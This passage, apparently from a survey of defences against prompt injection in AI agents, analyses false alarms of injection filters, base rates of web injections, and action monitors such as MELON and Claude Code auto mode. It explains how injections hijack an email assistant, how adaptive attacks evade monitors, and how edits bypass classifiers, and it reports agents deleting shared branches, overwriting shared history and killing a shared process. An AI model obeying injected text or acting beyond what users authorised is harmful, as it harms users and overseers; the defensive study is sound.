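A filter's false-alarm rate also depends on how familiar the data is. NotInject, a test introduced with PIGuard, contains 339 harmless prompts with words that are common in attacks. (Liu's 339 clean outputs are a different set.) A filter that flags many of these prompts is reacting to vocabulary rather than to an attempt to redirect the model. PIGuard's training was meant to reduce such errors, yet it still flagged 29.5 percent of AgentDojo's clean outputs, including a confirmation that a password had changed. The clean outputs contained no instructions, so resistance to trigger words wasn't enough to prevent false alarms on an unfamiliar kind of text.

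NotInject's prompts are artificial, and its creators warn that it may understate the problem for realistic requests. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) therefore collected 872 harmless prompts from public sets of chatbot conversations and instructions. They selected prompts about subjects such as security and system-prompt design, without checking whether any filter flagged them. They also wrote 600 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, including security lessons and role-play.

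Shire and Kim's best filter, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa, had an F₁ score of 0.988 on ordinary test data. It wrongly flagged 31.4 percent of the public prompts and 48.1 percent of the ones written for the test. Shire and Kim emphasize that these rates come from difficult examples and don't estimate the false-positive rate in ordinary use. Such errors might be common at a company whose customers often ask about security and rare at a hotel chain.

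A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem. In one training run, about a third of the 1,472 harmless prompts received an attack probability of at least 0.9, so they scored as high as real attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three kinds of classifier, and none gave both an F₁ score of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10 percent or less on the public prompts. For DeBERTa, the lowest false-positive rate with an F₁ score of at least 0.95 averaged 22.6 percent over five training runs.

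The simplest of the three classifiers counts words and short phrases, so its decisions are easy to inspect. Words such as "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden" raised its score considerably. It gave a 0.85 probability of being an attack to a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking. Shire and Kim suspect that the larger classifiers make similar associations, but they didn't examine those classifiers in the same way.

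A plain list of suspicious phrases had the same fault. On the ordinary test data, it caught only 3.5 percent of the attacks and raised no false alarms, but it flagged 23 percent of the harmless prompts about security.

The obvious fix is to add harmless examples of this kind to the training data. Shire and Kim added 419 examples, written in the style of their own prompts, and retrained two filters.

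| Filter | Own prompts flagged, before | Own prompts flagged, after | Public prompts flagged, before | Public prompts flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The added examples almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts they resembled but reduced them little on the public prompts. DistilBERT's improvement on public prompts was too inconsistent across training runs to rule out chance. Varying the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no clear difference. F₁ stayed the same on ordinary test data but fell slightly on text from specialized fields such as law and medicine.

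A developer who tested the retrained filter only on the researchers' own prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. Retraining on examples from public conversations might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't try this. They found that wording explained part of the remaining error. DeBERTa flagged 59 percent of the public prompts that contained phrases such as "act as" or "pretend to be", and 25 percent of the others.

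Prompt Guard 2 was one of the steadier filters in Liu's tests, but here it caught only 37 percent of the attacks in the ordinary test data. It flagged 15 percent of the harmless security prompts, fewer than the filters Shire and Kim had trained did.

### False alarms when injections are rare

The test data in these studies contain a far higher proportion of attacks than an agent is likely to encounter. Shire and Kim calculated how the precision of their DeBERTa filter would fall as attacks became rarer. If 1 input in 10 were an attack, 89 percent of the filter's alarms would be real. At 1 in 100, the figure would be 43 percent, and at 1 in 1,000 it would be 7 percent.

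Axelsson's calculation for intrusion detectors gives the result for even rarer attacks. Assume that 1 tool output in 10,000 contains an injection, and that a filter does as well as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, with 82.2 percent detection at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Out of 1,000,000 outputs, 100 contain injections, and the filter flags about 82 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless outputs, or 9,999. The precision is then

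82.2 / (82.2 + 9,999) ≈ 0.008

or about 0.8 percent, which means more than 120 false alarms for each real one. The detection rate is probably optimistic, since it comes from fixed attacks, but it hardly affects the result. A filter that caught every injection would have a precision of 1 percent.

The number of interrupted tasks matters more to the user. If each task involves 20 tool outputs and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean task is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Out of 10,000 tasks, about 20 would contain an injected output. The filter would catch about 16 of these injections and interrupt about 1,800 clean tasks.

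Real errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, a filter that always flags password-change confirmations would interrupt every task that includes one, and perhaps few others, so a developer could fix much of the problem by exempting that message.

For at least half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate could be no higher than about 1 in 12,000. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 clean AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold, but 339 outputs are far too few to show that it meets this requirement. If a filter's true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n independent harmless outputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. A filter with a rate of 0.5 percent, about 60 times the limit, would still have a chance of 0.995³³⁹, or about 18 percent, of flagging none of the 339 outputs.

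If a filter raises no false alarms on n harmless outputs, its true false-alarm rate f could still reasonably be as high as about 3/n, the rate at which the chance of a perfect result, (1 − f)ⁿ, is 5 percent. For 339 outputs, that is 0.9 percent. To establish a rate below 1 in 10,000 by this standard, a filter would have to pass about 30,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm. Liu's outputs also came from only 97 tasks, so many of them resemble each other and provide less information than 339 independent outputs would.

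The larger test, τ-bench, supports this caution. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7 percent of the test's 1,533 harmless outputs, or about 11. At that rate, if 1 output in 10,000 were injected, at most 1.4 percent of the filter's alarms would be real. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 outputs in the two agent benchmarks. Even if those outputs are treated as one independent sample, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.16 percent, or 16 in 10,000.

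### How common injections are on the web

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Measured rates are scarce, and the available ones cover public web pages. In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google's researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, such as "if you are an AI", then used the Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place in its document, and people checked the results.

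Most matches in Google's initial search were harmless, because they came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make an AI assistant recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and some were instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google found little sophistication, but the number of malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the number of pages affected, so its study doesn't give a base rate.

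*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) reports counts of prompt injections found in web pages. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches, grouping similar ones to save work. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. They appeared on 9,676 pages, or about 1 page in 124,000.

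With that base rate and the same filter as before, there would be about 1,500 false alarms for each real one. But the rate is uncertain in both directions. A search for known phrases misses injections with unusual wording, so the true number is higher, but many of the injections wouldn't harm a user. Khodayari and colleagues classified 15,387 injections, including those found through two other search services. About 4,100 were classified as attempts to protect personal data or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 as tests to identify AI visitors. Only 13 were attempts to obtain secret information.

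Few of the injections would have succeeded. In 5,200 trials, 13 models followed at most 8 percent of them when given a page as plain text, and about 1 percent or less when the page kept its structure. Many agents would miss about half of the injections, because these were in the HTTP headers that a web server sends before the page.

An average over the whole web is also a poor estimate of how often a particular agent will encounter injections. The 9,676 pages belonged to just 285 websites, so an agent working on one of those sites might encounter these injections constantly, while many others would never see them. Neither study covers email or calendars, where an attacker can send text directly to a chosen person. Emma's assistant could face a much higher base rate than an agent that reads random web pages, at least while someone is targeting her.

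The counts also show an advantage of signatures, their low false-alarm rate. Khodayari and colleagues' phrases matched 20,350 pages, of which 10,674 contained no injection. That is about 1 false alarm per 112,000 pages, roughly a thousandth of the 1 percent false-alarm rate at which researchers usually compare classifiers. As a result, nearly half of the flagged pages contained a real injection, even though injections were extremely rare. The number of missed injections is unknown, because nobody has searched the same billion pages for injections that use none of the 3,963 phrases.

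## Monitors that judge what an agent does (2025–2026)

An injection filter has to recognize an attack from text that the attacker wrote, whereas an action monitor judges the tool calls that an agent proposes or has already made. Intrusion detectors had to learn from past activity what was normal, but an action monitor can also compare each action with the user's stated request.

### Running the agent without the request

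Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, built a monitor on the observation that a hijacked agent follows the attacker's instructions whatever the user asked for. Let T be the user's task, O the tool outputs so far and C the agent's next tool call. If an attack has succeeded, then

P(C | T, O) ≈ P(C | O)

which means that the call is about as likely without the user's task as with it. In normal work, removing the task makes the call much less likely. MELON tests this at every step:

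1. The agent works on the user's task as usual and proposes a tool call, which MELON holds back.
2. MELON combines all the tool outputs so far into one text and gives it to the same model with a neutral request, which is to summarize the text but first follow any instructions in it.
3. MELON saves any tool calls that the model makes in this masked run.
4. MELON compares the agent's proposed call with all the saved calls, including those from earlier steps, and stops the agent if it finds a close match.

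Suppose the planted sentence in Emma's calendar hijacks her assistant, and the assistant proposes an email to the attacker's Gmail address. In the masked run, the model reads the same three appointments without Emma's request to count them, and also proposes an email to that address. Because the calls match, MELON stops the assistant before it sends anything. Without the planted sentence, the masked run would normally produce only a summary.

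The assistant might also answer Emma's question first and turn to the email later, while the masked run goes straight to the email. MELON can still match the two runs' calls because it keeps calls from earlier steps.

Two calls can serve the same purpose without being identical, so MELON converts each one into a vector and calculates the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and MELON raises an alarm if the cosine is above 0.8. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, because the model may word the message differently each time.

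A simpler monitor would raise an alarm whenever the masked run produced any tool call. Zhu and colleagues rejected this design because it would also stop agents that were ignoring the injection, like the filters that BASIS was meant to improve on.

The paper's full title calls the defense "provable". The proof concerns a version that repeats the masked run with n different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. If harmless calls have an expected score of μ and the threshold θ is higher, the chance of a false alarm is at most

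exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With 100 masked runs, a threshold of 0.5 and an expected score of 0.3, the limit is about 0.03 percent. A similar formula covers missed attacks. Both formulas assume independent errors, but runs of one model on the same text are likely to share many. An attacker may also find wording that pushes an attack's expected score below the threshold, and then extra runs would only make a miss more certain.

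### What MELON stopped and what it blocked

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack, using four wordings of the planted request, including the fake message from the user. The table gives averages over the four wordings for an agent running on GPT-4o. A task under attack counts as completed only if the agent also doesn't carry out the attacker's task.

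| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% |
| DeBERTa text classifier | 38.1% | 21.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o as a text filter | 81.4% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| MELON, with the user's request repeated after each tool call | 76.3% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

The text filters stopped the agent whenever they found an injection, so it completed few tasks under attack. MELON let the agent continue if the agent was ignoring the injection. Against the fake user message alone, MELON reduced successful attacks from 51 to 1 percent, but task completion fell from 54 to 33 percent. MELON needs a masked run at every step, which roughly doubles the cost of model calls.

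MELON also raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 tasks without an attack, or 9.28 percent, compared with 61.86 percent for the DeBERTa classifier and none for the GPT-4o filter. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine alarms pointed to real risks, because the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source without checking them. In one case, the user asked the agent to do everything on a to-do list posted on a web page, so anyone who could edit the page could give the agent orders.

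In another case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill gave the account number for the transfer. An attacker who changed the number could redirect the payment. But every bill has to state where to send the money, and a monitor that blocks the payment prevents the agent from doing an ordinary job. Security analysts would call such an alarm a benign trigger. Showing the user the account number and asking for confirmation would be more useful. The nine alarms also don't account for all the lost work, since the agent completed 12 fewer tasks with MELON than without it.

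These results come from fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues later got past MELON in most cases. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a newer model with newly generated attacks, which succeeded in 17.5 percent of cases without a defense and in 20 percent with MELON. All the published percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that the test had 40 cases. If so, the difference is a single case, and MELON neither helped nor measurably hurt.

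MELON may also be unsuitable for tasks that require no tools. *MINE* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, reports that MELON kept attack success low on a set of reading questions but reduced the share of correct answers to 9.8 percent.

### A classifier in place of the user's approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve each of these actions. Users approved 93 percent of the requests, and Anthropic concluded that many had stopped reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes an alternative in which classifiers replace most of the requests.

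Auto mode checks both the text the agent reads and the actions it proposes. A probe scans each tool output before the agent receives it. If the text looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. The agent still receives the text, so a false alarm from the probe doesn't end the task.

A second language model then judges the agent's proposed actions. It first does a fast check, answering only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If this check blocks an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the fast check, so the slower one adds little to the total computation.

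This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier that a dangerous action was safe. Leaving out the tool outputs keeps instructions planted in them from reaching the classifier. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a website for "validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it can still recognize that the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere. PromptSleuth's summarizing model, by contrast, has to read the hostile text.

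The classifier therefore can't check where the agent found a piece of information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a search or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching unauthorized actions. Removing the user's messages reduced misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

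### False blocks and missed actions

Anthropic measured how often auto mode blocked harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent, trying to help, went beyond what the user had authorized. For example, when one user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to send private data to an outside destination.

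| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data transfers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removed about 95 percent of the false blocks but more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through.

The 17 percent figure represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could reasonably lie anywhere between about 9 and 30 percent. The actions weren't injections, so the result doesn't show how often the classifier would miss an attacker's action. An injected request may be easier to recognize because it has nothing to do with the user's goal, or harder because the attacker can design it to look related.

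A false-positive rate of 0.4 percent still adds up over a long session. If a session has 200 actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55 percent, with an average of 0.8 false blocks per session. With the fast check alone, the average would be 17. The real chance may be lower, because the classifier doesn't examine file reads or edits within the user's project. If half of the 200 actions skipped the classifier and the 0.4 percent applied only to the rest, the chance would be 33 percent.

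In practice, blocks may be less common than this. About 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, included a block. Even if all these blocks were mistakes, wrongly blocking 0.4 percent of classified actions would produce that figure with only about 26 such actions per session.

Axelsson's calculation applies here too. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about 8 of the 10 overeager ones, along with about 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be justified.

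This matters less than it would for a security officer, because the agent deals with most of the false alarms itself. It receives a reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer approach, and Anthropic reports that it usually finds one. Auto mode involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm then adds a little computing time, which is far less disruptive than interrupting a task or taking up an analyst's attention, so a higher false-positive rate is acceptable for the monitor than for an intrusion detector.

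### Compared with human reviewers

Whether auto mode's 17 percent miss rate is acceptable depends on how well users catch dangerous commands themselves. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do programming tasks. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more requests.

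The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in a study environment, where mistakes couldn't damage their own projects. But the decline over a session supports Axelsson's concern about how people respond to frequent alarms. Users learn to approve requests when nearly all of them concern something harmless.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

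The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He also calls for more independent tests of Anthropic's results against prompt injection.

### No successful attack in 720 attempts

Anthropic had commissioned those tests from the company Trajectory Labs, which prepared 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times against each model. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

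| Model | Successful attacks without a monitor | Successful attacks with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each model |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost all the attacks on their own, so auto mode could hardly have improved their results. If the 0.09 percent is the average for these three models, only about 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded without auto mode. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well that monitor works. It provides more evidence about Auto-review, the monitor in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which prevented about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

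Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models or monitors in the table. Ten runs of the same scenario also provide less information than ten different scenarios. If each scenario works either every time or never, the sample contains only 72 independent tests, and the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent.

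Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attack worked in three or four out of five trials in each configuration. Willison later agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic prompt injection.

In another commissioned test of the classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, so the result didn't depend on whether the agent would have resisted. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Apollo had held back. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the old one had caught, a side effect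 that Nachenberg had also described in antivirus rules. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

### When the user is the suspect

A monitor can also look for users who direct an agent to do something harmful. In that case it can't judge the agent's actions by the request, because the request itself may be harmful. It needs information about what the user has permission to do.

In October 2026, the data company Snowflake published a review of such a monitor, which it had tested on its own agents' activity. The monitor reads a whole session, including the user's requests, the agent's plan, the tool calls and their results. Its main target is misuse of agents for cyberattacks, not prompt injection. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that it had flagged:

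| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Possible detection | 2 |
| More information needed | 26 |
| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 |

Precision was therefore 3.4 percent, or 8 percent if all 28 unresolved cases are real. Most of the flagged sessions were benign work that resembles an attack, such as checking permissions or testing the company's defenses. Snowflake found that neither the type of activity nor the model's confidence could make up for missing information about which work was authorized.

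Snowflake warns that these figures don't represent accuracy in normal use. The reviewers examined only sessions that the monitor had flagged, so the results don't show how many cases it missed. In some of the 21 confirmed cases, an agent had exceeded its instructions, although the monitor wasn't designed to find every such case.

A separate account from Snowflake shows how much the missing information matters. The company ran the monitor on about 6,000 sessions by employees whose job is to test its defenses by attacking them. The monitor initially found risky activity by all of them, but issued no alerts after it took their authorized work into account. In about 12,000 records of agents working for ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One case was a real problem, in which an agent had shut down a process for everyone using a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms,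 caused by development work that looked like a search for computers on a network.

Snowflake now checks about 18,000 records a day and flags fewer than 0.2 percent of them, or at most about 36. A small team could review that many, even if most are harmless.

### Before and after a tool call

An attack on an email assistant passes through several stages, and a defender can try to predict the outcome at each one. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) studied about 460,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public contest whose data Microsoft released. To win, a participant had to make an assistant email specified content to a specified address. Nearly half of the attacks got past the defenses but caused no tool call, and only 0.72 percent succeeded completely.

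Hashmi and colleagues trained classifiers on attacks from the contest's first phase and tested them on attacks from the second. For comparison, they mixed the attacks from both phases and split them at random. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| What the classifier predicts | F₁, random split | F₁, second phase | Ranking score, second phase |
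|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an attack that passed the defenses causes a tool call | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Whether that call uses the attacker's address | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Whether that call contains the attacker's content | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The low F₁ score for tool calls in the second phase again shows how much a random split can inflate a classifier's score. Hashmi and colleagues also conclude that outcomes become more predictable once the assistant has called a tool, so a defense should check the details of the call.

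The table supports the prediction part of this conclusion only weakly. F₁ depends on how common the positive cases are, as Pendlebury and colleagues showed with Android malware. If 85 percent of the calls used the attacker's address, a classifier that always predicted "yes" would have an F₁ of 0.92. The ranking scores are less sensitive to the share of positive cases, and they are no better after a tool call than before.

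The advice to check the call is still reasonable, for the simpler reason that a program can compare the recipient's address in the call with the user's request. Before the call, a defender has to guess what the assistant will do.

Hashmi and colleagues added comparisons of this kind to a text detector. The checks look for signs such as a new recipient or an email requesting an action the user didn't mention. At a strict threshold, the average F₁ score over five collections of attacks was 0.41 with all the checks and 0.28 with only the text detector and its rules. The best of five published text classifiers reached 0.22. But the full system caught only 2.3 percent of the attacks in a collection from Nvidia, and Hashmi and colleagues haven't yet tested it in a working email assistant.

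### Harmful actions that look routine

A monitor can judge an agent's actions better against the user's request than against a profile of past activity, but the request seldom lists everything the user would allow. When Anthropic examined auto mode's misses, it found that the classifier had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history, which is one way to do that, but the user had not approved it.

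The same action can also be right or wrong depending on facts outside the request. Sending code to a company's private storage is routine, but sending it to a public site could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic therefore changed auto mode to check whether the destination is public, private or trusted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether monitors can make such distinctions. Each of its 40 scenarios comes with four sets of permissions, so a monitor can't rely on recognizing the operation alone.

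Attackers can exploit this ambiguity, much as mimicry attacks exploited system-call profiles. In a sample of errors from the email study, 44 percent were missed attacks disguised as ordinary correspondence, especially meeting confirmations. If Emma asked her assistant to answer her invitations, emailing an unfamiliar client would be part of the job, so a monitor would need to find something wrong with that particular client or message.

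### Harm without a suspicious tool call

Action monitors also miss attacks that change only what the agent tells the user. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal was a text answer, such as one persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, so there was no harmful tool call for MELON to match. Auto mode's action classifier has the same limitation because it doesn't receive the agent's answers.

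Ten more attacks succeeded because the agent already had some of the information the attacker wanted. It used that information directly, while the model in the masked run looked it up again, so the calls didn't match. In the remaining eight, the agent invented either the information or a tool that didn't exist.

Other actions never reach the monitor. Auto mode lets the agent edit files in the user's project without asking the classifier, because developers can normally review and reverse such edits. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with ambiguous permissions in which agents often edited files when the expected command was unavailable. These 93 edits made up 36.8 percent of the actions that changed something, and none of them went through the classifier. Monitors need to check every way an agent can reach the same result.

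Agents that delegate work create a similar gap. When one agent gives a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything it does may look authorized. Auto mode checks the task when the agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It checks again when the second agent returns its results, in case an injection hijacked that agent during the task.

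### Actions that nobody can undo

Behavior monitors on ordinary computers often had to wait for a program to act. A monitor can check an agent earlier, because a tool call has no effect until other software carries it out. MELON and auto mode both judge the call before it runs. Reviewing finished sessions, as Snowflake did, helps investigators but can't recall a sent email or restart a process that other people were using.

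Judging each call in advance doesn't remove the problem entirely. An agent may take several harmless-looking steps before the one that reveals the attack, and by then it may already have copied private data where others can read it. Auto mode deals with some of these cases by considering earlier steps. For example, if the agent writes a program and then tries to run it, the classifier judges what the program would do.

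In August 2026, Anthropic described a category of "hard denies" for the most serious actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. The classifier is now told never to approve these actions, even if the user asks for them. Users who still want to take one must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

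## Fixed rules on what an agent may do (1994–2026)

Anthropic's hard denies are fixed rules, but a language model still determines whether an action falls under them. Permission rules can also run as ordinary program code, which does not make exceptions in response to injected text. Intrusion detection researchers wrote such rules for Unix programs in the 1990s, and others have built similar ones for agents since 2025.

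### Policies for privileged programs

Ko, Fink and Levitt (1994) proposed an alternative to signatures and learned profiles in *Automated detection of vulnerabilities in privileged programs by execution monitoring*. They wrote specifications of what a program should do, and a monitor reported any other behavior. They focused on programs that run with full privileges, as Forrest and colleagues did two years later.

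*Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in a Distributed System* (Ko, 1996) illustrates the method with rdist, a program that keeps copies of files identical on several computers. To update a file, rdist creates a temporary file, writes the new contents to it, sets its owner and permissions, and gives it the old file's name. An attacker can replace the temporary file with a link to the system's command shell just before rdist sets the owner and permissions. Rdist then changes the shell's permissions, and anyone who starts that shell has full control of the machine.

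Rdist makes the same system calls in the same order during this attack as during a normal update. Forrest and colleagues expected their detector, which recorded only the order of calls, to miss attacks of this kind. Ko's policy also covers the files involved. Its main rules allow rdist to:

- read files that are open to every user or that rdist itself created
- create files in the temporary directory or the user's home directory
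- change the owner or permissions of files that it created
- rename files that it created, if the new location is in the user's home directory

None of these rules mentions links or the shell. When Ko ran the attack, the monitor reported two violations, because rdist had changed the owner of one file and the permissions of another, and had created neither. An attack on an undiscovered flaw would raise the same alarm if it made rdist do either of these things.

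In Ko's log, the monitor reported the violations 0.07 and 0.14 seconds after they happened, when the shell's permissions had already changed. He notes that an operating system could check each operation against the same rules beforehand and refuse any that broke them. The monitor also detected attacks on two mail programs, and a case in which two users modified the password file at the same time, although each was using an ordinary program.

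### The cost of writing policies

Because a policy doesn't depend on past activity, it should raise few false alarms. In *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection*, Uppuluri and Sekar (2001) report that their system detected known and unknown attacks in the 1999 DARPA evaluations, with very few false alarms and modest effort. The harmless activity in those evaluations was artificial, so McHugh's doubts about the evaluations' false-alarm figures apply to this result too.

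In 2002, Sekar, Gupta and colleagues acknowledged in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* that specifications were less effective than anomaly detection against new attacks, especially network probing and denial of service. A flood of requests can overload a server even if the policy permits each one.

Ko found most of his policies fairly easy to write because each program had a narrow job. Some programs were unsuitable, such as the login program, which checks a password and then opens a shell. A tampered version that admitted the wrong person could make exactly the calls the policy permits. Other policies depended on the site, since one organization may want its web server to publish files that another keeps private.

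The audit records also limited the rules. Ko wanted a rule that the password program may change only the entry of the user who started it, but the records showed only that the program had opened the password file for writing, not what it had written. He also had to translate each policy into monitoring code by hand, and he couldn't guarantee that the policies would catch every attack.

### SQL injection and the parameterized query

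Web developers found a fix for SQL injection that doesn't involve detecting anything. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's orders by inserting a last name into a database query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'Smith'`

An attacker enters `x' OR '1'='1` as the name. The apostrophe after the x ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

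The second condition is always true, so the database returns every customer's orders. The shop could put a filter in front of the website that searches for the attack's text, or it could use a parameterized query, in which the website sends the database `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?` and supplies the name separately. The database fixes the structure of the query first and then treats whatever the visitor typed as a name.

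| Text entered as the name | Filter that blocks `' OR '1'='1` | Filter that blocks every apostrophe | Parameterized query, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x' OR '1'='1` | Blocked | Blocked | No customer found |
| `x' OR '2'='2` | Returns everyone's orders | Blocked | No customer found |
| `O'Brien` | Query fails | Blocked | Returns O'Brien's orders |

The narrow filter misses a trivial variation of the attack, and the broad one blocks a real customer. The parameterized query avoids both errors because it doesn't depend on identifying attacks. But it doesn't control who may see which orders, so a visitor who types "Smith" gets Smith's orders unless the website has a separate rule against it.

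With such a fix available, web developers have little reason to rely on a filter that catches most attacks but not all. Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a 95 percent detection rate is a failing grade in web security.

### Why prompts lack an equivalent

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection may never have a fix comparable to the one for SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, largely because of better defaults. Those defaults work because a database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far.

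In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The developer can put markers around the CV or train the model to ignore instructions inside it. These measures make the attack harder but do not rule it out. His argument depends on how current models work, so it is weaker than a proof like Cohen's.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can usually fix such a program, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can, and to limit the system's actions with safeguards that don't depend on a model.

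One rule he recommends is that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While reading a stranger's email, Emma's assistant could do only what the stranger was allowed to do. This would prevent the theft of her data, but it would also block many of the tasks she wants an assistant to do.

### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) keeps more of these tasks possible by planning them before any model reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and other researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model chooses the actions without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen "alarmingly little progress"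 in the two and a half years before CaMeL.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's parts and proposes an extension. In a task adapted from an example in Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection*, Emma asks her assistant to email confidential meeting notes to George, using the address in his last message.

The privileged model reads only Emma's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, it might look like this:

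```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
message = get_last_email("George")
address = quarantined_model("Find George's address", message)
send_email(address, notes)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the notes and attaches a record of where they came from and who may read them. Here, the permitted readers are Emma and the people who attended the meeting, including George.
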